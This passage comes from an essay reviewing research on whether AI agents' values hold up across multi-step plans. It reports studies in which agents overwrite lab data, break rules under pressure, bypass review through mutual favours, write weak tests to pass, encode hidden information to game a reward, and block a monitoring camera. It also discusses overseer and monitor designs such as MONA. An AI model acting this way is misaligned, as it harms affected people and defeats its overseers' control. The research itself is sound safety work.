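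Plaut used one benchmark, one training method and models with at most 14 billion parameters. He also hasn't ruled out that the caution lasted only because his helpfulness training was weak.

### Practice on harmless tasks

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports much more damage from the later training. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary examples of browsing the web or writing code, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the results for code.

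| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |

The three smaller models also completed more of the harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, with Llama rising from 24 to 62 per cent. But this is weaker evidence about values, because before fine-tuning these models could complete only 2 to 5 per cent of ordinary web tasks, so they would have failed at many harmful ones too. Two of the three refused slightly more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning. The refusals in the table are stronger evidence, because a model can refuse without any coding skill.

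The models hadn't lost their values altogether. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning made Llama much more likely to open with words that begin the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model's answers to start with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, though its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22 to 10 per cent. An automatic search found other openings that restored many refusals while barely reducing success on ordinary tasks. The fine-tuned models could evidently still distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, but they usually didn't act on the difference.

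Plaut's result is compatible with this one. His models learned to be careful on tasks with many steps before he trained them to be helpful, while Hahm and colleagues started from models that had only their developers' safety training. The two studies also measured different things, since most of Plaut's tasks called for handling a legitimate request carefully rather than refusing.

### Instructions that only say how

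An agent can become less safe without being retrained. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" in a different sense from the one used so far, to mean a set of written instructions for planning a task, using tools and recovering from errors. The agent receives these instructions along with the request. The researchers compiled them from successful runs on harmless tasks, then tested five models on pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks covering online tools, computer use and a simulated household.

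The skills raised success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the unsafe action rate by 10.3 points. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent carried out at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, and it rose for every model on every benchmark. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With skills, it recognized the risk but still put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

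The agents might have been reacting to the extra text rather than to what it said, so the researchers varied the text:

| Text supplied with a harmful request | Average unsafe action rate |
|---|---:|
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 39.1% |
| Skills chosen at random | 43.4% |
| Skills relevant to the request | 53.4% |

In another test with one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark. Revising the instructions over 100 rounds, guided only by results on harmless tasks, raised success on such tasks by another 9.6 points but also raised the rate of unsafe actions by another 4.9 points.

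Competence probably explains some of this, since an agent that doesn't know how to carry out a harmful request will take fewer harmful actions. It can't explain the phone case, because the first agent refused. This result is a problem for premise 2, because the model, request and available actions were the same in both runs. The only difference was sound advice on how to proceed, which didn't cover whether to proceed.

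### When nobody asks for harm

Tests with ordinary requests are closer to the question about new plans, since a hospital that wants to cut its storage bill isn't asking for anything harmful. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which the agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these results were data entry errors and overwrote them with lower ones.

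Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only mentions what depends on the target being reached. Four of the 12 models tested also judged the runs, but a model's verdicts on its own runs didn't count towards its score. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with no deliberate violations in 80 runs, and Grok 4.20 did worst, with violations in 62.8 per cent of its runs. Most models had a violation rate of 25 per cent or above. Newer versions weren't reliably safer than the ones they replaced. Five of the nine model families improved, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance, but the rate for OpenAI's GPT models rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

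The benchmark also contains two scenarios that call for nearly the same steps. In both, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results reach a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Nobody has established why, but if the models' values were tied mainly to individual steps, they should have behaved similarly in both scenarios.

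Li and colleagues then asked each model to judge its own violating runs. The share rated unethical ranged from 61 to 96 per cent across models. Judging a finished run is easier than noticing a problem halfway through a task, so the models may have missed problems during the task that they recognised afterwards. Even so, many of these failures look more like the case where the agent foresees the loss of the hospital's records and goes ahead than the case where it never foresees the loss.

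The scenarios are stress tests, so the rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The same is true of the 90 computer tasks in *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), which were refined until they reliably led agents to pursue a goal regardless of whether it was safe, sensible or possible. The nine models tested, all now superseded, set out to do something undesirable in 80.8 per cent of the tasks on average and completed it in 41.3 per cent. These figures include tasks that were merely absurd, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk.

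Thirty of the tasks are more relevant because the request is harmless and the problem appears only while the agent is carrying it out. In one, the user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, but the file contains a death threat. In another, the user wants to share meeting notes with colleagues, but the document also contains private notes. Agents completed the undesirable action in 52.5 per cent of these tasks.

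According to Shayegani and colleagues, an agent would refuse to post the threat if the request included it. So a model can have the right value and apply it at the start of a task but not in the middle. Premise 2 has to hold both at the start and in the middle.

### Is the limit in the text?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that safety training of this kind can't work for agents, because it gives the model the wrong sort of information. If a chatbot writes a defamatory article, the harm is in the words, and developers can train a model to recognize such words. But the command to delete user 7731 is the same string of characters whether the account's owner asked for the deletion or a stranger hid the instruction in a web page. Write $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority that an action $a$ exercises and $A$ for the authority that the user granted. The action oversteps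 when

$$\text{auth}(a)\nsubseteq A.$$

Li and Zhao argue that $A$ isn't in the text the model reads, so the model can only learn surface signs of danger. They also point out that the usual safety score can't detect this problem, because it records whether an agent refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. An agent that uses a tool with access to a whole account gets the same score as one that uses a tool limited to the right folder.

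This would seriously weaken premise 2, because a model could have seen "delete a user" thousands of times and still have no way to tell whether it is allowed to delete this particular one.

Li and Zhao's position paper draws its evidence from three earlier studies. In one, attackers presented account deletions as product tests, and models trained to resist hidden instructions carried them out in 78 per cent of attacks, although the original model had refused in the example given. In another, with no attacker involved, agents kept to the least authority they needed in fewer than 15 per cent of requests. Li and Zhao conclude that a separate program that knows what the user has permitted should check each action before it happens.

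The best reply is that the text often does show the limit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested this with 97 office scenarios, 12 openly available models and 13,968 runs. In each scenario with a rule, the agent can't finish its task without breaking the rule. For instance, a payment may need two signatures, but the payment tool shows only one. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent should do what it can, then stop and report. The researchers put the rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task points to. In some runs, they also pressed the agent to finish, with an instruction at the start and up to six automatic reminders.

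| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. The researchers examined 98 of these runs more closely, and in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. So the agents had seen the rules but overrode them, usually citing the user's goal.

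Most of these models did badly, but the results counter the claim that training can't work. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in only 1.0 per cent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 per cent. Both were given the same documents, so the difference must come largely from how training had taught them to act on what they read.

A model can also learn what to do when the text doesn't mention permission, because it can detect the omission. Plaut's safety-trained agent asked about the dose for this reason. An agent that always asks will be less useful, but it won't exceed its authority.

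Part of Li and Zhao's argument still holds despite this reply. A model that has only text to go on can't always detect a forged permission. Lee and colleagues' results also support Li and Zhao's point about surface signs, since the same rule had much more effect in the user's request than in a document, even though the user had no authority to lift it in either case. A check outside the model would help with both problems. But the argument shows only that learned values need accurate information about permission, which many ordinary tasks provide.

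### Bad steps or bad combinations?

In all the experiments so far, the typical failure involves a step that was unacceptable in its context, such as guessing a dose, overwriting a laboratory result, posting a threat the agent has just read, or approving a payment with a signature missing. Several of the harmful requests were unacceptable from the start. These results count against premise 2.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate program that checked each proposed action against the request and all earlier steps. With the one model they tested, the checker cut the unsafe action rate from 87 to 44 per cent on household tasks, from 31 to 7 per cent with online tools, and from 66 to 20 per cent in computer work. So in the last two settings, a checker that reviewed one action at a time could identify and stop most unsafe actions when the agent proposed them.

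The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 also seem to have involved individual steps that were unauthorized. Lee and colleagues mention agents that turned to out-of-bounds methods on tasks they couldn't solve, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) cites unauthorized coordination among agents at OpenAI. Deliberate misuse is different, because people can split a harmful aim into requests that each look plausible (*Reassembling Distributed Risk*, 2026).

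Only two of the eight experimental studies of agents discussed here aimed mainly to study how acceptable actions combine into unintended harm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) calls this safety drift. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share the summary with the team. The agent finds the records, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a file and sends an email that includes the raw customer data. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 tasks and counted a violation in all 100 runs that involved research and communication, but in only 4 of the 90 that involved system administration.

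These figures don't isolate the effect of combining steps. The labels came mostly from rules about which tools the agent had used and how sensitive its files were, and the rules couldn't take into account what an email said. An agent that read a confidential file and then sent a properly anonymized summary could be labeled a violator. If the email does contain customers' data, anyone who knows what is in it can tell that sending it is a bad step. Dhodapkar and Pishori define drift as a harmful sequence in which each action is safe given its context, but they argue against checking single steps by assuming that the checker ignores this context.

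Choudhury and colleagues study a closer case, in which several agents work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each agent may edit its own files but needs a reviewer's approval to edit anyone else's. Suppose one agent, Alice, needs a change to a file owned by another agent, Bob, and the reviewer is unavailable. Bob is allowed to edit his own file, so he makes the change for her. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but together they have avoided the review, and the change may break a third party's service.

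Across four models, the agents did each other favours in 58.8 per cent of runs on the researchers' own benchmark, even though nobody had told them to and they shared no reward. In some tasks, the obvious way to help would damage an absent team's work, but a safe alternative existed. In those tasks, 43.7 per cent of the completed favours caused the damage.

Avoiding the review takes both Alice's request and Bob's edit, but Bob's edit breaks Dave's service by itself, whatever Alice did before. Choudhury and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any harmful change must be a single edit that lies outside the editing agent's own task. Someone who knew that changes for other agents were supposed to go through review might also call Bob's edit unacceptable, even though he had permission to make it.

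None of these studies isolates a harm that comes only from combining acceptable steps, and some couldn't have found one. Zhang and colleagues count actions that break a safety rule, and Lee and colleagues check whether a protected item has changed. Both measures would miss a plan that did harm without breaking a safety rule or changing a protected item, so the lack of examples is not evidence that such plans are rare.

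A cleaner experiment could follow the table of the hospital's two deletions. Researchers would choose two actions and measure the result of taking neither, each alone, and both. People would confirm that each action was acceptable given what the agent could see at the time. That check would exclude cases where a single agent deletes one copy and then the other, but allow cases where two agents act at once or where a long series of actions each does too little harm to matter. Comparing the allowed cases with a single action that does the same amount of damage would show whether agents' values fail more often on combinations of actions than on single ones.

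## Does judging the whole plan solve the problem?

No matter how often acceptable steps add up to harm, an optimist can drop premise 3 and have the model apply its values to a plan's predicted result. But the model then has to judge results well, including those of plans unlike any in its training.

### Why judging might be the easy part

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's view. His argument relied on a passing remark, in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that a reward model (a network that learns to score outputs as human raters would) usually generalizes better than the model it trains.

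Millidge pointed out that developers can often build a good reward model by adding a small network, or even a single linear layer, to a large language model and training it with little effort. This suggests that the large model has already learned most of what judging requires. People write constantly about what they value, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns their values with almost no extra training.

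A judge can also be pessimistic. If it treats plans it is unsure about as bad, it loses only some good opportunities. A planner has no such easy rule, because it has to explore and take the right risks to achieve anything.

Millidge's best-known argument is that judging is easier than generating. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, and far more people criticize outcomes than produce them. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. He thinks few human problems come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

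The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because a small layer that judges a plan can only use what the large model has computed about it. For example, a linear layer will miss the loss of the hospital's records unless the large model already represents the fact that no copy remains.

Millidge cautions that a reward model may have flaws that a planner will find if developers train the planner directly against it without restraint, especially if the planner is much more capable than the reward model. He says this gap in capability is typical of current systems.

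How much damage this does depends on the judge's errors. Suppose that the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's errors are independent of those values and follow the same curve. If an agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, that plan will have an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. About half of its score is error, but it is still a very good plan.

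Now suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the judge scores at 10. A search through 1,000 plans will include such a plan about 10 per cent of the time, and a search through 100,000 almost always will. Whenever the search includes one, the agent will choose it. So a rare large error can ruin the result, while modest errors only make it disappointing. Large errors are presumably most common among plans unlike any the judge has seen.

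### From proofs to consequences

One critic agreed that language models understand human values reasonably well, but didn't think the comparison with proofs applied to alignment, because a proof contains everything needed to check it, while a plan doesn't contain its consequences. The critic imagined an AI that hands over a million lines of code and promises that running it will produce a cure for cancer and do no harm. It might be impossible to confirm this before running the code, and the AI may know a crucial fact that the judge doesn't.

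A defender of Millidge's view replied that checking is easier than doing in many parts of life. Managers check their employees' work, buyers find efficient air conditioners without much investigation, and social reformers correctly identify faults that they can't fix. The critic answered that the relevant task is to verify *in advance* that an action will turn out well. I think the critic's point is stronger, because some mistakes, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, can't be reversed the way a buyer can return a bad air conditioner.

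One working example is enough to show that a plan can achieve its goal, but to show that the plan does no harm, a judge has to rule out every way it could cause harm. A ten-step plan contains 1,023 groups of one or more steps, any of which might have a harmful effect, and a 50-step plan contains about a million billion such groups.

However, a judge that can predict the final state doesn't need to examine each group, only to notice that the hospital will have no records left. Millidge's claim is therefore convincing for results that someone has already described accurately. Producing that description is difficult because it takes foresight. Foresight should improve as models become more capable, but the judge's foresight has to improve too.

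### Can the judge keep up with the planner?

Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with a sceptic from Conjecture, an AI alignment company. They imagined a planning AI that proposes plans and a supervising AI that helps people evaluate them. The sceptic pointed out that developers can't train the supervisor on plans as complex and dangerous as the ones it will eventually have to assess. Suppose the supervisor can reliably judge plans that extend one day ahead, and the planner then learns to plan years ahead. The planner might propose a terrible plan, and the supervisor and the people it advises might approve it.

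Christiano responded by asking how the planner had learned to do this, since it hadn't carried out any dangerous long-term plans either. It might have improved at deduction, for example, or learned a method that works for a few steps and extends to many. Whatever the mechanism, he expected it to help the supervisor too.

In the simple design they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same network, trained on the same data and experiments. The planner's reward depends on how people evaluate its plans with the supervisor's help. The supervisor's reward depends on how accurate people find its answers about the plans' effects. Those answers should be at least as accurate as the beliefs implicit in the planner's choices, though the supervisor doesn't need perfect foresight. If the planner chooses a plan because it would take power away from people, the supervisor's answers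 should be able to reveal this to them.

This is a good answer to the claim that the ability to plan must exceed the ability to judge plans. Its weak point is the supervisor's own training, because where people can't tell whether an answer is accurate, a convincing falsehood can earn as much reward as the truth. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem, saying he was focused on cases where the planner understands something implicitly but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge.

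The design also can't reveal what the planner doesn't know. A supervisor could catch an agent that foresees the loss of the hospital's records and goes ahead anyway, but if the agent doesn't foresee the loss, the supervisor probably won't either.

The two men agreed in principle that a model combined with even a simple tool, such as pencil and paper, can think in ways that the model alone does not. The combined system could deliberately disempower people even if nothing in the model represented that fact. The sceptic expected more and more of the important thinking to happen in such larger systems, where a supervisor inside the model would miss it. Christiano replied that this mostly replaces the original problem with the AI's task of aligning the larger system it becomes part of, and that someone still has to explain why that task would be so hard. He expected AIs to be much better than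 people at such problems by the time the problems became severe.

Even if a judge keeps up, developers can't safely confirm it by giving the judge a real opportunity to approve a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think it is hopeless. He can be confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance, and an AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. But as AIs become more capable, they have dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer that are safe for testing.

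### When small misjudgements add up

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2026 that developers should work directly on what he calls value generalization, the ability to extend goals to situations they weren't written for. People state their goals in terms such as "money", "lives" and "happiness". If an AI comes to understand the world in new terms, those goals may no longer have a clear meaning.

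Armstrong wants a method that limits the global error and not only the local one. He borrows these terms from numerical integration, in which a computer traces a curve in many short steps. The local error is the mistake in a single step, and the global error is the distance from the true curve at the end. If each step multiplies the existing error by $L$ and adds a new error of $\delta$, then the error after $n$ steps is

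$$E_n=\delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $n\delta$ if $L=1$. With $\delta=0.001$ and 100 steps, the final error is about 0.01 if $L=0.9$, 0.1 if $L=1$, and 138 if $L=1.1$. A test of single steps would give the same result in all three cases.

If an agent's understanding of a value drifts a little in each new situation, testing its judgement one situation at a time could be badly misleading. Armstrong is right about what to measure, but his demand is not yet a method. He says that with a good theory of generalization, developers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any person would. He hasn't shared all the details of how he intends to achieve this.

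Armstrong also thinks a judgement depends heavily on which features of a situation the judge picks out. He tested this with the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's version described the chicken only as a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude argued that the fellow was human. It noted the resemblance to the story but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

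One deliberately misleading prompt is weak evidence, but the hospital's agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might correctly predict that its plan will lower the bill by 20 units and that every service will still be running tomorrow. It could then apply its values perfectly to that description and approve the plan, because the description leaves out the records.

### Feedback on steps and on results

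Developers who want a model to learn good judgement must also decide what to give it feedback on. People training models in mathematics faced this choice early, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), researchers in 2022 introduced the terms for two kinds of reward model, one that scores only the final answer and one that scores every step, an approach called process supervision. The researchers also found, surprisingly, that a reward model trained only on final answers could learn to approximate feedback on the steps.

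Agents' actions are harder to score than the lines of a proof. GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments on combining skills, gives every decision in a run the same credit, as Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*. But more detailed feedback can also cause problems if it conflicts with the run's outcome.

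*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows when rewarding each step still favors the actions that lead to the best result. A score based only on the latest information can favor other actions, because it may leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value, such as the record of the hospital's first deletion.

Developers who already have a reward for the result can safely add rewards for steps. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and reward the agent for the change in it. In the simplest case, with no discount for later rewards, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, as the values of the hospital's steps did, and the extra rewards add up to $\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is the same at the end of every plan, the extra rewards change every plan's total by the same amount, so they can't change which plan is best. They can speed up learning, but they don't correct any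 mistake in the reward for the result.

Another approach is to teach the judge how steps depend on each other. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores each action on how likely it is to lead to the goal and how it relates to the actions around it. This improved agents' performance, but a step can bring an agent closer to its goal and still be unacceptable. A reward model for steps is also still a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026), like Millidge, warns that models trained directly against such judges can exploit the judges' systematic errors.

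### Rewarding a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring each step isn't enough if the agent also learns from later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes those rewards back to earlier actions, so an agent can learn to take a step that looks good at the time but makes a later score easier to earn dishonestly.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

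$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}].$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast, so that training favours the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no extra reward if the action turns out better than the overseer expected.

Suppose the hospital's agent earns 10 units of reward for each deletion but loses 1,000 if a monitoring program reports that no copy remains. Muting the monitor takes effort, which subtracts 1 unit. With ordinary reinforcement learning, muting it and then deleting both copies earns $-1+20=19$, while deleting only one copy earns 10, so training favours muting the monitor. With MONA, muting the monitor earns −1 plus whatever the overseer thinks it is worth. If she sees no use in it, training doesn't favour it, even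 if she never suspects that it would let the agent delete both copies without the penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

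In the second, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but questioned identical finances when the applicant was English, and it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as was possible without that information, and changing the nationality made little difference.

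(The threat of being caught may not explain the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model *for* mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They think it was already inclined not to mention the subject.)

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, where an agent had to push one into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not.

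These results show that developers can remove the incentive for some harmful plans without being able to recognize those plans. But the first two settings had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to produce this kind of cheating. In another setting, where two agents bid in auctions, the expected collusion never became stable under ordinary training, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

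### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA helps less with the original storage plan, in which each deletion earns its 10 units immediately, so the agent doesn't need to learn from later rewards to make both deletions. The outcome depends on whether the overseer knows that the local copy is gone when she forecasts the value of the second deletion.

Accurate forecasts would solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the value of continuing perfectly after the action, MONA finds the best possible plan. If $r^A$ instead equals the value of continuing as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results rely on step values adding up to the value of a plan when each is correct for the state in which the agent acts. They also assume that someone can supply those values.

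Using actual outcomes to improve the forecasts can undo the benefit. In the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Prediction markets could also backfire, because traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without mentioning that it would be undeserved.

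So approval has to depend on whether an action *seems* good to the overseer. This reduces performance. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

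The overseer can predict how useful an action is without knowing how to finish the task herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right arrangement because evaluating plans is easier than producing them. MONA therefore depends on Millidge's claim being true, but only for plans that people can follow. It deals with stranger plans mostly by making agents less likely to learn them. That is a sensible safeguard, but it means losing some of the new plans that made the optimistic argument valuable.

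MONA also doesn't prevent harm that a single step can do, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. It removes an incentive to set up harmful plans, but an agent could still set one up by accident, or because other training had given it a reason to.

### Would a new combination look unfamiliar?

If neither the model nor its overseer can predict a plan's result, the agent can still stop or ask for help. Plaut's research agenda builds on this idea by having agents learn to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Millidge advises treating uncertain cases as bad, which also requires a judge that can tell when it is uncertain.

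Plaut and his colleagues have proved that this can work under certain assumptions. One of their algorithms learns by asking a mentor for help and avoids irreversible mistakes along the way. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. Another works without a mentor, but it depends on stronger assumptions and needs a safe action to fall back on, such as doing nothing.

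Detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult in practice. In CoinRun, the game with the moved coin, a simple rule worked better than the sophisticated detectors. The agent asked for help if it had spent a while on a level without solving it. That rule catches an agent that is visibly failing, but the hospital's agent would quickly succeed at lowering the bill, so the rule wouldn't make it ask for help.

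New combinations of familiar parts are especially hard to detect. A detector that looks for unfamiliar steps will find none. It could look for unfamiliar groups of steps instead, but the results depend heavily on the group size. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of step and $10^8$ training plans, a detector that reacts to any unfamiliar group of three would flag fewer than one in 1,000 new ten-step plans, so the agent would almost never ask for help. If the detector reacted to unfamiliar groups of four, it would flag practically all of them, and the agent would almost always ask for help.

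Developers could also train several judges and have the agent stop when their ratings conflict. Additive judges would all rate deleting both copies positively, and kernel models like those that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied would never rate it negatively. More flexible networks might give conflicting ratings, depending on how each happened to generalize from the three familiar cases.

A more promising approach is to ask the agent whether it can rule out harm, however familiar the situation looks. Plaut and his colleagues told language model agents that they could quit, and should quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. The agents' average safety score rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. An agent with this instruction might check how many copies remain before deleting one, even if it had deleted spare copies thousands of times.

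The check would still fail if two agents each deleted one copy at the same moment. Plaut says this kind of harm, where each agent's behaviour is safe on its own, is at most loosely related to the problem his agenda addresses.
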